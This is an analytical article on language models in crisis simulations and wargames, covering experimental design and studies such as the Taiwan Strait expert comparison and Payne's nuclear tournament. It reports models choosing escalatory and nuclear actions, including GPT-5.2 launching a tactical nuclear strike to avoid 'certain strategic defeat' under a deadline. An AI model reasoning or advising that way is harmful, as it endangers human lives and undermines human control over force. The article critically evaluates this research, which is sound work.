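# Human decision-makers advised by AI in crisis simulations and wargames

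## Crisis simulations, wargames and the roles AI plays in them

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and then face consequences determined by an opponent, a rule set or a facilitator. If the conflict is a political confrontation and the players act as a government council, the exercise is usually called a crisis simulation. Armed forces, research institutes and universities run these games because there is almost no record to study of the events they care about, especially war between nuclear powers.

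Researchers now use AI in crisis simulations and wargames, most often language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and respond to written instructions. Some studies have a model play in place of people and compare its choices with theirs. Others give human players a model as an adviser and examine how its advice affects their decisions. A government that intends to keep people in charge of the use of force needs the second kind of study, because studies of models playing by themselves can't show how AI advice affects the people who receive it.

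### One move of a council game

Games proceed in moves, which are rounds in which the players receive information and commit to a decision. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the full script of a game about the Taiwan Strait, and its opening move is a fair example.

The game begins with a slide briefing, where players learn that Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group and have fired light weapons at a US helicopter. Each player takes the part of a senior deputy on the National Security Council staff, such as the deputy secretary of state or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They get a list of the forces within reach, a planning horizon of seven days, and the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. The designers wrote the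 game so that no option, including doing nothing, is the best one.

The team talks it over and fills in a form. It describes the end state it wants in free text and ticks as many orders as it likes from a list of seven. The orders range from firing at nearby vessels to holding fire at all costs, and several in between set how much to leave to the ships' new automated defences.

China then responds, but nobody plays its side. The researchers wrote two Chinese responses in advance, one expansionist and one calmer, and assigned them to teams at random. Whatever the team advised, the president switches the automated defences on and a US destroyer opens fire on the militia boats.

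Other designers have people decide how the game responds to players' moves. In the Sigma games of 1964, senior officials of the Johnson administration played through a war in Vietnam. After each round, a control team of regional and military experts decided how well the bombing had worked, how American opinion had shifted and what Hanoi did next, according to a Hoover Institution interview with Jacquelyn Schneider, the political scientist who directs its wargaming programme. This is called adjudication. It lets players see the results of their choices, but gives the umpires a great deal of power. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that umpires work under time pressure and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want.

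A script removes that hazard and presents every team with a comparable second move. The price is that the players' decisions stop mattering to the story. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, count consequences among the four marks of a wargame, next to human players, an immersive scenario and rules, so a fully scripted game sits at the edge of their definition. (Schneider herself says that this definition fits badly with many of the historical games in Hoover's archive.)

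Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, call games quantitative if players choose from a fixed menu and qualitative if they respond freely. Menu choices are easy to count and compare, but players cannot choose an option the designer left out. This is a serious limitation when studying whether AI widens or narrows the options people consider.

### What a game is for, and what it is not

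Some games are designed to teach and others to answer a question. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides the second kind into exploratory games, which examine an unfamiliar problem, and analytical games, which researchers repeat many times to draw inferences. A game's purpose affects how far its results can be trusted. Tecott notes that an instructor who wants students to leave with a healthy fear of nuclear escalation may tilt the adjudication to produce it. A scholar who later finds the records in an archive could mistake the tilted outcome for a research finding.

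Researchers need to run a game more than once to compare results. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes an early attempt to do this at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, with a superpower crisis game in which the designers could change a key variable and play again. Schneider's series on cyber operations and nuclear command ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. Where a team decides together, it counts as one observation, so the sample is much smaller than the number of players. Schneider says most US Defense Department games are run only once or once a year.

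Survey experiments cost less than wargames. A respondent reads a short description of a crisis, with some details varied at random, and answers alone, without colleagues to argue with or an adversary who responds. Reddie (2024) lists this strategic interaction as something surveys fail to capture. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors add that games are more immersive and that their players more often resemble real officials. Tecott agrees that a game may be more lifelike than a survey, but says it may still reveal little about how a leader behaves when millions of lives are really at stake. In Schneider's experience, players' expertise matters most in technical and tactical games, but on questions of grand strategy her undergraduates play much as professionals do.

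In a military field experiment, by contrast, serving personnel use working equipment or software on a task from their job, such as drafting plans under time pressure, and researchers measure how fast and how well they do it. This can show that a tool speeds up a headquarters, but it usually leaves out the political stakes and the thinking opponent.

### Four roles for AI

In a parallel comparison, such as the Taiwan Strait study by Lamparth and colleagues, a model and human teams play the same game separately. Researchers can see where the model's choices resemble the teams' and where they differ, but not what a team would have done if it had received the model's recommendation. People might ignore aggressive advice, for example, or follow only part of it.

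Some researchers use no human players at all. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a program in which language models can play every role, and used it to run a dispute between two invented countries. When they instructed both leaders to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict followed in 1 of 20 runs. It followed in 4 of 20 when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 of 20 when both were. They caution against taking the raw frequencies seriously, and note that a game without human players is strictly a simulation. The results do show how a model responds to its instructions. Panda and Reddie argue more generally that wargames played by models produce data about models.

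A model can also advise, giving people an assessment or a recommendation while they make the decision. An advice experiment gives this advice to some players and not to others, and is the only one of these designs that measures its effect.

A model can also play the adversary, which wargamers call the red team, and Snow Globe allows this too. Such a game can show how people cope with an AI opponent, and the organisers don't have to find experts on the adversary. But if the players become more aggressive, they are reacting to something the opponent did, so the result doesn't show how AI advisers affect people.

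Finally, AI may be part of the scenario, for instance as a new weapon or a capability that intelligence attributes to a rival. The players then decide what to do about an AI that exists only in the briefing. Schneider reports that players in her US-China game do not much trust the AI-enabled weapon and want a human overseeing it. This finding is about delegating the decision to fire, and people who would never do that may still be happy to let software draft options for them.

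A single study can use AI in more than one of these roles, which makes its results easy to misread. The Taiwan Strait game includes an AI weapon in its scenario and language models among its players, but no player received AI advice.

### Measuring the effect of advice

To measure the effect of AI advice, researchers need a comparison group that plays without it. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes such games for nuclear crises. It recommends simplifying the mechanics, providing AI decision support in some games but not others, and playing dozens or hundreds of times. If teams are randomly assigned, those with and without the AI should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in their choices to the AI support.

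If a team decides differently when it has an AI adviser, the cause could be the recommendation itself or the fact that it came from a machine. Any recommendation may influence a team, because it draws attention to one option and gives a player who already favoured that option an argument for it. To separate the two effects, the experiment needs another group that receives the same recommendation, word for word, from a person.

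An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that researchers score the severity of each team's actions from 0 to 10. Teams without an adviser average 4.0, teams with a human adviser 5.5, and teams with an AI adviser who gives the identical text 6.0. The total effect of the AI's advice then splits into two parts:

(6.0 − 4.0) = (5.5 − 4.0) + (6.0 − 5.5)

Of the 2.0 points, 1.5 come from the recommendation and 0.5 from the fact that a machine gave it. An experimenter without the human-advice group would see only the 2.0-point increase and might well attribute all of it to the adviser being a machine. The reverse error is also possible. If the human adviser had moved teams to 7.0, the AI would still have raised severity above the level of teams with no advice, but by less than the human adviser had.

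Holding the wording of the advice constant removes other features that distinguish real AI advisers, such as how quickly they answer and how much they write. Comparison with the human-advice group therefore isolates the effect of the advice's source, and a study of those other features has to vary them deliberately.

The source of advice is worth isolating because of two opposite tendencies. One is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when the other available evidence points against it. For example, a radar crew would show this bias if its screen labelled an aircraft as a hostile missile and the crew fired, although the aircraft's course and signals pointed to a friendly plane. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in several fratricides, attacks on its own side. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later effort to improve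 the vigilance of Patriot operators, attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures, so automation bias can be at most part of the explanation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of their case studies and stress that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice more than equally good advice from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that many avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human.

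Experiments need different features to measure algorithm aversion and automation bias. Algorithm aversion is defined by comparison with human advice, so measuring it requires a group that receives advice from a person. Measuring automation bias requires the AI to give some wrong advice and the players to have evidence that could reveal the error. If the AI is always right, researchers can't tell whether players are following it blindly or using good judgment. Because the two tendencies have opposite effects, an average effect near zero may hide some players who follow the AI too readily and others who dismiss it.

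### Early attempts to take judgement out of the game

People wanted to replace human judgement in wargames long before language models existed. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) reconstructs two rival "Cold War Games" that RAND staff built in the 1950s. The mathematicians' 1954 version reduced the world to quantities. Players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies, and a table fixed the results of a hydrogen bomb attack in advance. In the simplest case, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital and 30 per cent of its population. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the Middle East player then occupied them both.

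RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed their own game. Regional specialists played governments and could take almost any plausible action. Referees judged the results, and a committee called "Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. They played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. Participants described a crushing sense of responsibility.

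Emery's explanation is that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral intuitions. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The two games differed in players, rules and secrecy (the mathematicians played with the boards in full view), so the results cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Emery also acknowledges that the reasons for the early bombings are uncertain.

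Lamparth and colleagues cite the article for the claim that early American efforts to replace players with computer models led to more nuclear use. The 1954 game does not fit that claim because people made its moves. Its designers tried to make the players behave like machines. The mathematician Olaf Helmer wrote that a participant acts as "something like an analogue computer", turning stimuli into decisions. The episode provides evidence about rigid and abstract games, but little about how a computer would have played.

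Real machine players followed later. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) describes a RAND project for the Defense Department that automated the whole political-military game, including the decision-makers. The aim was to make the reasons for each action explicit and reproducible, so that analysts could dispute them. RAND's Strategy Assessment System of the 1980s accepted both human players and expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Language models can handle open-ended play, which the older programs could not, but they lack much of the older programs' transparency. As Panda and Reddie observe, it is hard to establish why a model chose what it did.

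People, meanwhile, made the decisions in Proud Prophet, the most famous game of the decade. In 1983, several hundred participants from across the US government played it around the clock for twelve days. Frank Jones describes it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the main decisions through stand-ins, while the economist Thomas Schelling directed the umpires. The Soviet team attacked in Europe. As NATO's line began to break, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery, assuming Moscow would then accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team responded in kind. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other, and the game ended in a general nuclear war that killed half a billion people.

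According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded ideas such as launching on warning and using nuclear weapons early. The official report remains heavily redacted, so this account rests largely on what Bracken and the game's organiser, Phillip Karber, have said since. The game was also run only once, with nothing to compare it to. Even so, experienced officials who followed existing doctrine reached catastrophe in the game without a machine to advise them. Studies of AI advisers therefore need to compare decisions made with AI advice to those people make unaided, without assuming that the unaided decisions would lead to peace.

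### Language models in defence planning

Official use of language models is harder to document than the experiments. Lamparth and colleagues said in 2024 that tests by governments had motivated their work. By 2026, researchers were treating the military adoption of AI as well under way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares the US Military Academy with the general public, starts from the expanding integration of AI in armed forces, but it is about decision-support systems, which need not involve a language model. In April 2026, Panda and Reddie saw many productive uses for language models around wargaming, and judged that human control still best describes how a real nuclear war would probably unfold. These statements describe a general direction, but they do not identify a headquarters that plans operations with a language model or a decision that a language model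 has changed.

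## Expert teams and language models in the same Taiwan Strait crisis

Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played the Taiwan Strait game in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, worked through the same two moves separately. An earlier version of the study, published in conference proceedings in October 2024, covers 107 players in 21 teams and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both versions come from the same project, so the larger one is not an independent replication.

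The experts came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. The researchers designed the game to study how an AI weapon affects escalation, so two of the three features they varied at random concerned the ships' automated defences. Teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly either 95 to 99 per cent or 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests. They also read either that the crew had trained thoroughly in conditions much like the crisis or that only part of the crew had any hands-on practice.

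The third feature, China's posture, came in move two. In the expansionist version, Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe for reunification, and Beijing declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters. In the calmer version, Beijing condemns the shooting and announces exercises, but its militia boats have withdrawn from the carrier group.

Move one offers seven orders, and move two offers fourteen options, which range from diplomacy and economic incentives to cyber operations, a draft and an invasion. Each game therefore produces 21 yes-or-no answers, and almost every number in the study is based on them.

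### One model writes the whole meeting

Lamparth and colleagues used a single model to simulate all six players on a team. The model received the briefing, the options and short descriptions of the players, and was told to simulate a wargame among humans and to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. It first wrote a discussion among the six players, about 1,050 words per move in the main comparison, and then filled in the team's form.

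To make the imaginary players realistic, the researchers drew their backgrounds from a survey the real players had completed, keeping the real combinations of age, experience and other traits. They made up ten teams and ran each through all eight combinations of the three random features (2 × 2 × 2), for a total of 80 games. They ran another 80 whenever they changed something, such as the length of the discussion or the wording of the instructions.

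The model was instructed to predict what a group of officials would do, which limits what the results show about its advice. A staff officer who wants advice would ask what the group ought to do, and the same model might answer that differently. So where a model departs from the human teams, the direct finding is that it predicts their choices badly. Lamparth and colleagues go further and urge policymakers to be cautious about following AI strategy recommendations. That seems reasonable, since a model may well show the same tendencies when giving advice, but the study did not test whether it does.

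### How far the choices agreed

GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the share of games in which the model chose the action and the share in which the human teams did.

Lamparth and colleagues call this considerable agreement and support it with a plot in which each game is a point. The human games overlap with the model games but not with a set of random games. The comparison with random games is a weak test, because any player who has read the briefing will look human next to them. Random games amount to flipping a coin for every box on the form, so about half of them include an order to attack China.

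Oddly, the oldest model agreed with people most often. One possible reason is that models become more deterministic as they become more capable, which *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports in its review of earlier research on models as experimental subjects. If 60 per cent of human teams choose an action, a model that chooses it in every game matches the majority but not the human frequency. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

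GPT-3.5 was also the most violent of the three models. Compared with GPT-4, it ordered the ships to fire on nearby Chinese vessels in 23 more games per hundred, set the AI weapon to fire automatically in 19 more, and called up reserves or began a draft in 52 more. GPT-4 chose a defensive military posture in 42 more games per hundred than GPT-3.5, cyber operations in 31 more, and domestic intelligence-gathering in 25 more. GPT-4o ordered fire on the vessels as rarely as GPT-4 did, but chose special operations in 22 more games per hundred.

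The model that matched the experts on the most actions was also the most ready to open fire. Counting matches gives every action equal weight, though some matter far more than others. A model that agreed with the experts on twenty actions but opened fire in 60 per cent of its games, compared with 10 per cent of theirs, would score 20 out of 21, yet it should not be trusted with military decisions. Lamparth and colleagues are aware of this and claim agreement on the condition that all actions count as equally important.

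The proceedings version reports that in move one, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely than the human teams to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to let the AI weapon fire by itself, and GPT-4 to let it pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. In move two, the models favoured both a surge in defence production and economic incentives for China. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to escalate than the human teams in move one and showed no clear pattern in move two.

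The result is mixed, and they write in their abstract only that the simulated responses "can be more aggressive". Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of nuclear crises played by models, summarises the comparison more strongly, as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Which side is more aggressive also varies between games. In a separate George Mason University game, also set in the Taiwan Strait but with different events, the humans escalated and the AI played defensively, according to NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024).

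Lamparth and colleagues also calculated an aggressiveness score. They counted the aggressive actions a team chose, subtracted the de-escalatory ones, and divided by the total number of actions. They sorted the 21 actions into these two groups themselves and warn that the sorting is subjective and suits only relative comparisons.

The classification of actions as aggressive is coarse. Firing on nearby vessels counts as one aggressive action, and so does leaving both targeting and firing to humans. In move two, twelve of the fourteen options count as aggressive, and domestic intelligence-gathering counts the same as invasion. With so many options classified as aggressive, a player can look more aggressive just by selecting more of them, if "all actions" means the actions on the menu rather than the ones selected.

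The researchers used the same sorting to test whether the models' simulated teams stayed hawkish if they started out that way, as people in wargames tend to do.

| Players | Actions matching the human teams (of 21) | Probability of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | Probability of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 0.94 | 0.65 |
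| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The probabilities are high in every row, as expected when nearly every action on the second menu counts as aggressive. The differences between the last two columns are more informative. A restrained first move lowered the probability of aggression by 29 points for the human teams, 26 for GPT-4, and only 13 or 14 for the other two models. GPT-4 was closest to the human teams by this measure, although GPT-3.5 matched them on far more individual actions.

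### Six officials who rarely argue

The transcripts of the simulated meetings resemble human play much less than the forms do. Almost every official speaks once, briefly, and agrees with the previous speaker. In one GPT-4 game, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs proposes putting the ships' defences on full automatic fire, and the deputy director of national intelligence advises against it. The vice chairman never replies, and after the others have spoken, the chair announces that the group is converging. In another game, the deputy secretary of state would prefer to hold fire at all costs, but immediately concedes that this may be impractical and joins the majority.

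Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It persisted even when they told the model that the players had to reach an agreement through discussion. The officials differed only on the AI weapon and how far to trust its accuracy. The discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to the two later models, and the researchers expect further improvement as models become more capable.

This is a serious loss for anyone hoping to replace a human game with a simulated one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a wargame's value lies partly in how the players reach their decisions, especially in games that run only once or twice. If no player ever changes another's mind, the transcript shows little about how those decisions were reached.

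The discussion did make the models' choices more aggressive, though. The researchers compared games in which the model stated the team's choice at once with games in which it first wrote one or more stretches of discussion, each about 350 words long. Discussion brought the aggressiveness scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level, while GPT-4o tended to overshoot it. With discussion, the models also chose more actions overall, which took them further from the human average. They gave passive orders, such as holding fire at all costs, less often.

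Lamparth and colleagues wanted to know whether a model chooses an answer first and then writes a conversation to fit. They see no sign of this, because the answer changed with the length of the conversation. Their data do rule out the simplest version, in which the conversation has no effect on the answer, but they don't show that the officials' arguments caused the change. Six officials who speak once each will mention several options, and the model may then select whichever ones were mentioned. This would also explain the longer lists of actions.

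GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when asked for an immediate decision, and about as aggressive when they wrote out a simulated meeting first. The researchers chose three rounds of discussion for their main comparison after seeing these results, so the agreement they report applies to a setting they picked knowing the human scores. A user who asks the same model the same question in a different format may get a different policy recommendation on China.

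Instructions also affected the models' choices. In one set of runs, the researchers left the president's three priorities out of the briefing. Restoring them made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels in 17 more games per hundred and use automatic fire in 14 more. GPT-4 didn't become more violent, but it dropped the order to hold fire unless fired upon in 24 games per hundred, and the order to hold fire without the president's approval in another 24. GPT-4o dropped the first of these orders in 10.

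All three models became less restrained when given a list of priorities that ends with avoiding escalation. This isn't necessarily a misreading, because the briefing ranks the priorities and puts the lives of service members first. But the models responded to the same three lines with quite different amounts of violence. No human team played without the priorities, so it is unknown whether people would have shifted in the same way.

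Changing the mix of ages, professions and genders among the players had no significant effect on any action. Even when the researchers described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist", or every player as an "aggressive sociopath", they found no significant change in either move for any model.

This contrasts with the Snow Globe runs of Hogan and Brennen, in which making the leaders hawkish sharply increased the number of wars. The results may differ because Snow Globe gave a leader's character to the model playing that leader, whereas in the Taiwan Strait game one model wrote the lines for a whole committee and was instructed to be realistic about how people behave. Because a committee of six sociopaths is not realistic, the model may have written an ordinary one instead. Lamparth and colleagues say it is unclear whether models would do better if each simulated a single player. With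 the current method, a planner who tried to simulate a more hawkish cabinet would get roughly the same behaviour as from any other cabinet.

### What 48 teams can detect

In the proceedings version, China's posture changed the choices of both people and models, and the weapon crew's training changed neither. The weapon's accuracy changed the models' choices but had "no effect" on the human teams, with an asterisk marking a tendency that fell short of statistical significance. There were too few teams to conclude that models take a weapon's error rate into account and experts don't.

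Suppose that 30 per cent of the teams with the less accurate weapon put it on automatic fire. How common would that order have to be among the teams with the more accurate weapon before the experiment could be expected to notice a difference? By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of the cases where nothing is going on, and should catch a real difference 80 per cent of the time. The second figure is the test's power. For two groups, or arms, of n teams each, a standard approximation says that the two shares p₁ and p₂ must satisfy

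2·arcsin√p₂ − 2·arcsin√p₁ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The arcsine only stretches the scale so that a given gap is about equally easy to detect near the ends and in the middle. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

Lamparth and colleagues do not state how many teams were in each arm. If the 48 teams split evenly, each arm had 24, and the right-hand side is 0.81. A baseline of 30 per cent contributes 1.16 on the left, so the other term has to reach 1.97, which corresponds to a share of about 69 per cent. The order to fire automatically would therefore have to become more than twice as common for the test to detect the change reliably. With the 21 teams of the proceedings version, ten or eleven per arm, the share would have to rise to about 86 per cent.

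A rise from 30 to 50 per cent would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to send such a weapon to the Taiwan Strait. With 24 teams per arm, the test would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting it with 80 per cent power would require about 93 teams per arm, or about 830 players in total at this study's average team size.

If 7 of 24 teams chose automatic fire in one arm and 12 of 24 in the other, the difference would be 21 percentage points and not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 48. A table would record this as "no effect", even though the experimenters would have learned that the weapon's accuracy probably doesn't make automatic fire much rarer and might make it far more common.

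Models don't face this limit to the same degree, because another game costs next to nothing. Eighty games, 40 per arm, are enough to detect a rise from 30 to about 61 per cent, and researchers can run more. So the same effect may be present in both models and experts, but detected only in the models because their sample was larger. The finding about China's posture is better supported, because a difference detected with so few teams is usually large, although small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect.

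The count of matching actions has the same weakness, because an action counts as a match when the test finds no significant difference. If 30 per cent of the 48 human teams chose an action, a model would have to choose it in about 55 per cent of its 80 games for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. GPT-3.5 and the human teams could therefore differ by twenty percentage points on some of the 16 actions counted as matches.

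However, the number of matches between the models and the experts rose when the number of human teams grew from 21 to 48, from 13 to 16 for GPT-3.5 and from 8 to 10 for GPT-4. More data makes a test more sensitive, so if the early matches had appeared only because the tests were weak, some of them should have turned into differences. The increase instead suggests that the first 21 teams were a little unusual and that the models were closer to experts in general than they had seemed, provided that nothing else in the analysis changed.

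### Newer models, with students in place of experts

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer describe current language models. By early 2026, researchers who wanted to test ChatGPT were testing version 5.2, and GPT-3.5's tendency to choose a military draft is no evidence of how that version behaves. The study is still useful for its evidence that small changes in set-up can change a model's choices, and for its design, which anyone could repeat.

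No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with current models and a similar number of experts. Much of the newer testing has no human participants. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight leading models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, repeating every prompt five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. The results show with some precision how the models differ from one another, by domain and by the state receiving the advice, but not how officials would have answered. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that researchers should judge AI players against human play, but acknowledge that repeating human games is expensive.

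The most recent comparison with people uses students. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) took four exercises that instructors had run in graduate programmes at American universities, in partnership with the New Lines Institute, and gave the same material to six models. The introduction cites the cost of human exercises as a reason to study models. The paper's correspondence address is at a company, Mantis Analytics, which may have a commercial interest in the findings.

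The four exercises covered the Middle East, the confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan and trade, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States whose actors included Amazon and the Red Cross. Each group of students played one actor and made three choices per round, one economic, one on security and one political, each from a menu of three to six options. Agreement is the share of these choices on which a model picked the same option as the students.

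| Model | Agreement in round one (63 choices) | Agreement in round two (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.540 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.533 | 0.262 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.476 | 0.156 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.460 | 0.333 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.254 | 0.225 |

Because the menus are so short, a player who picks at random will agree with the students between one time in six and one time in three. For example, the first-round menus for the United States in the Taiwan exercise had five, six and five options, which gives random agreement of about 0.19. The better models were clearly above that level in round one, but most of them were close to it in round two.

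It is harder to determine what score would match human performance, because each actor's choices come from a single group of students and nobody knows how often a second group would have made the same ones. Gemini's 0.54 would be almost as good as a human score if two groups agreed only 60 per cent of the time, but poor if they agreed 90 per cent of the time. The Taiwan Strait game avoids this problem because all 48 teams faced the same decision, so the data include their disagreements.

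The ranking deserves little weight either, because a figure of 0.54 on 63 choices has a margin of error of about 12 points in each direction. Solopova and colleagues also measured overall agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students included, so the students differed only slightly from the models.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall in agreement between rounds as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis grows more complicated. But part of the fall comes from the absence of the wildfire exercise in round two. That exercise had only one round, and models and students agreed most in it. Its six actors made three choices each, which accounts for all 18 choices missing from round two.

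The other feature is the prompt that Solopova and colleagues print, which asks the model for both rounds, and for every actor in the exercise, in a single answer. The students heard and discussed the results of round one before they chose again. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the models chose their second moves without learning how the first had turned out. People in that position would probably drift away from the better-informed students too. The experiment would have to give the models the real results of round one before its second-round figures could provide much evidence about strategy.

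Exact agreement is also a harsh measure, because it counts every mismatch equally. In the Taiwan exercise, the students playing the United States opened with sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, the mildest economic option available. ChatGPT did the same. Claude, Mistral and Qwen chose the next step up, pressing allies to limit trade with China. Gemini cut semiconductor technology exports by 10 per cent and Grok by 50 per cent. All five count as equally wrong, although Claude, Mistral and Qwen were one step away from the students' choice and Grok was three.

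To measure such distances, Solopova and colleagues compared the severity of the chosen options on a scale that the instructors had set, from low to extreme. Severity rose significantly from round one to round two for all six models, most strongly for Mistral and least for Qwen, and the students' choices also became more severe. Part of the rise may come from the menus, if the instructors offered harsher options in round two. Hostile and conciliatory options can also receive the same rating. A complete halt to semiconductor exports is rated "high", and so is an announcement that the United States will lift all its trade restrictions and tariffs on Chinese goods. A model that moved from a phone call to a sweeping concession would register as more severe, so the rise cannot be read as escalation without knowing which options produced it.

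## Escalation by models and by people

Writing about AI and war tends to merge three claims. The first, which is behind most of the headlines, is that language models choose severe actions when they play a crisis simulation alone. The second is that people escalate more when they know a rival relies on AI. The third, which matters most to a government considering an AI adviser, is that people escalate more when a model advises them. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

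Most of the evidence concerns models playing without people. It includes the nuclear tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* and a smaller test by League and Dawson, which had different results. *Algorithmic Stability*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report on games it ran in 2023, comes closest to testing how people respond to a rival's AI. There is a good deal of argument about whether a model's advice makes people escalate, but very little data.

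### A nuclear crisis between two models

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but State Beta had the larger army.

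In each turn, the model first writes an assessment of the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is. Finally, it announces an intended action, privately chooses its actual action, which may differ, and explains how that choice fits its prediction. Both sides decide at the same time, so neither can react to the other's move until the next turn.

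The actions come from an escalation ladder, a list of steps in order of severity that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Of its 30 rungs, eight are concessions, one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions, eleven run from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten are nuclear. Payne assigned each rung a value between −95 and 1000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions, without the values or a ranking.

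The table shows how often each model reached the nuclear levels. Each appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | "Tactical use" (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

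Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached the top rung twice through the game's accident rule, which sometimes raises a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs. It had chosen rung 950 in one game and rung 725 in the other.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In the nine games without one, it reached 450 in only 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. In the twelve with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of its eight games against other models. In one of these, a contest over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won.

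Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the model is told that the enemy is about to launch and that success requires decisive nuclear action, which would push a model to escalate even without a deadline. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the same scenario, when no deadline was enforced, so the deadline probably contributed to the escalation.

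### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

Accounts of the tournament differ on what its best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. King's College London's summary is titled *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but it quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, also gives the figure for tactical use. Panda and Reddie give 95 per cent both for signalling by at least one side and for tactical use.

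The paper reports that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and that both sides did so in 20 (95 per cent). It also reports that at least one side reached rung 450 or above in 95 per cent of games, which is again 20. The one game that stayed below 450 must be the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself over the credibility of an alliance, because neither side went above rung 125 in its 40 turns.

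King's College London also states that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than threatening. This is consistent with the 95 per cent figure, which counts every game in which at least one player crossed the threshold. Counted by player, the percentages in the table amount to 32 crossings in 42 appearances, or 76 per cent.

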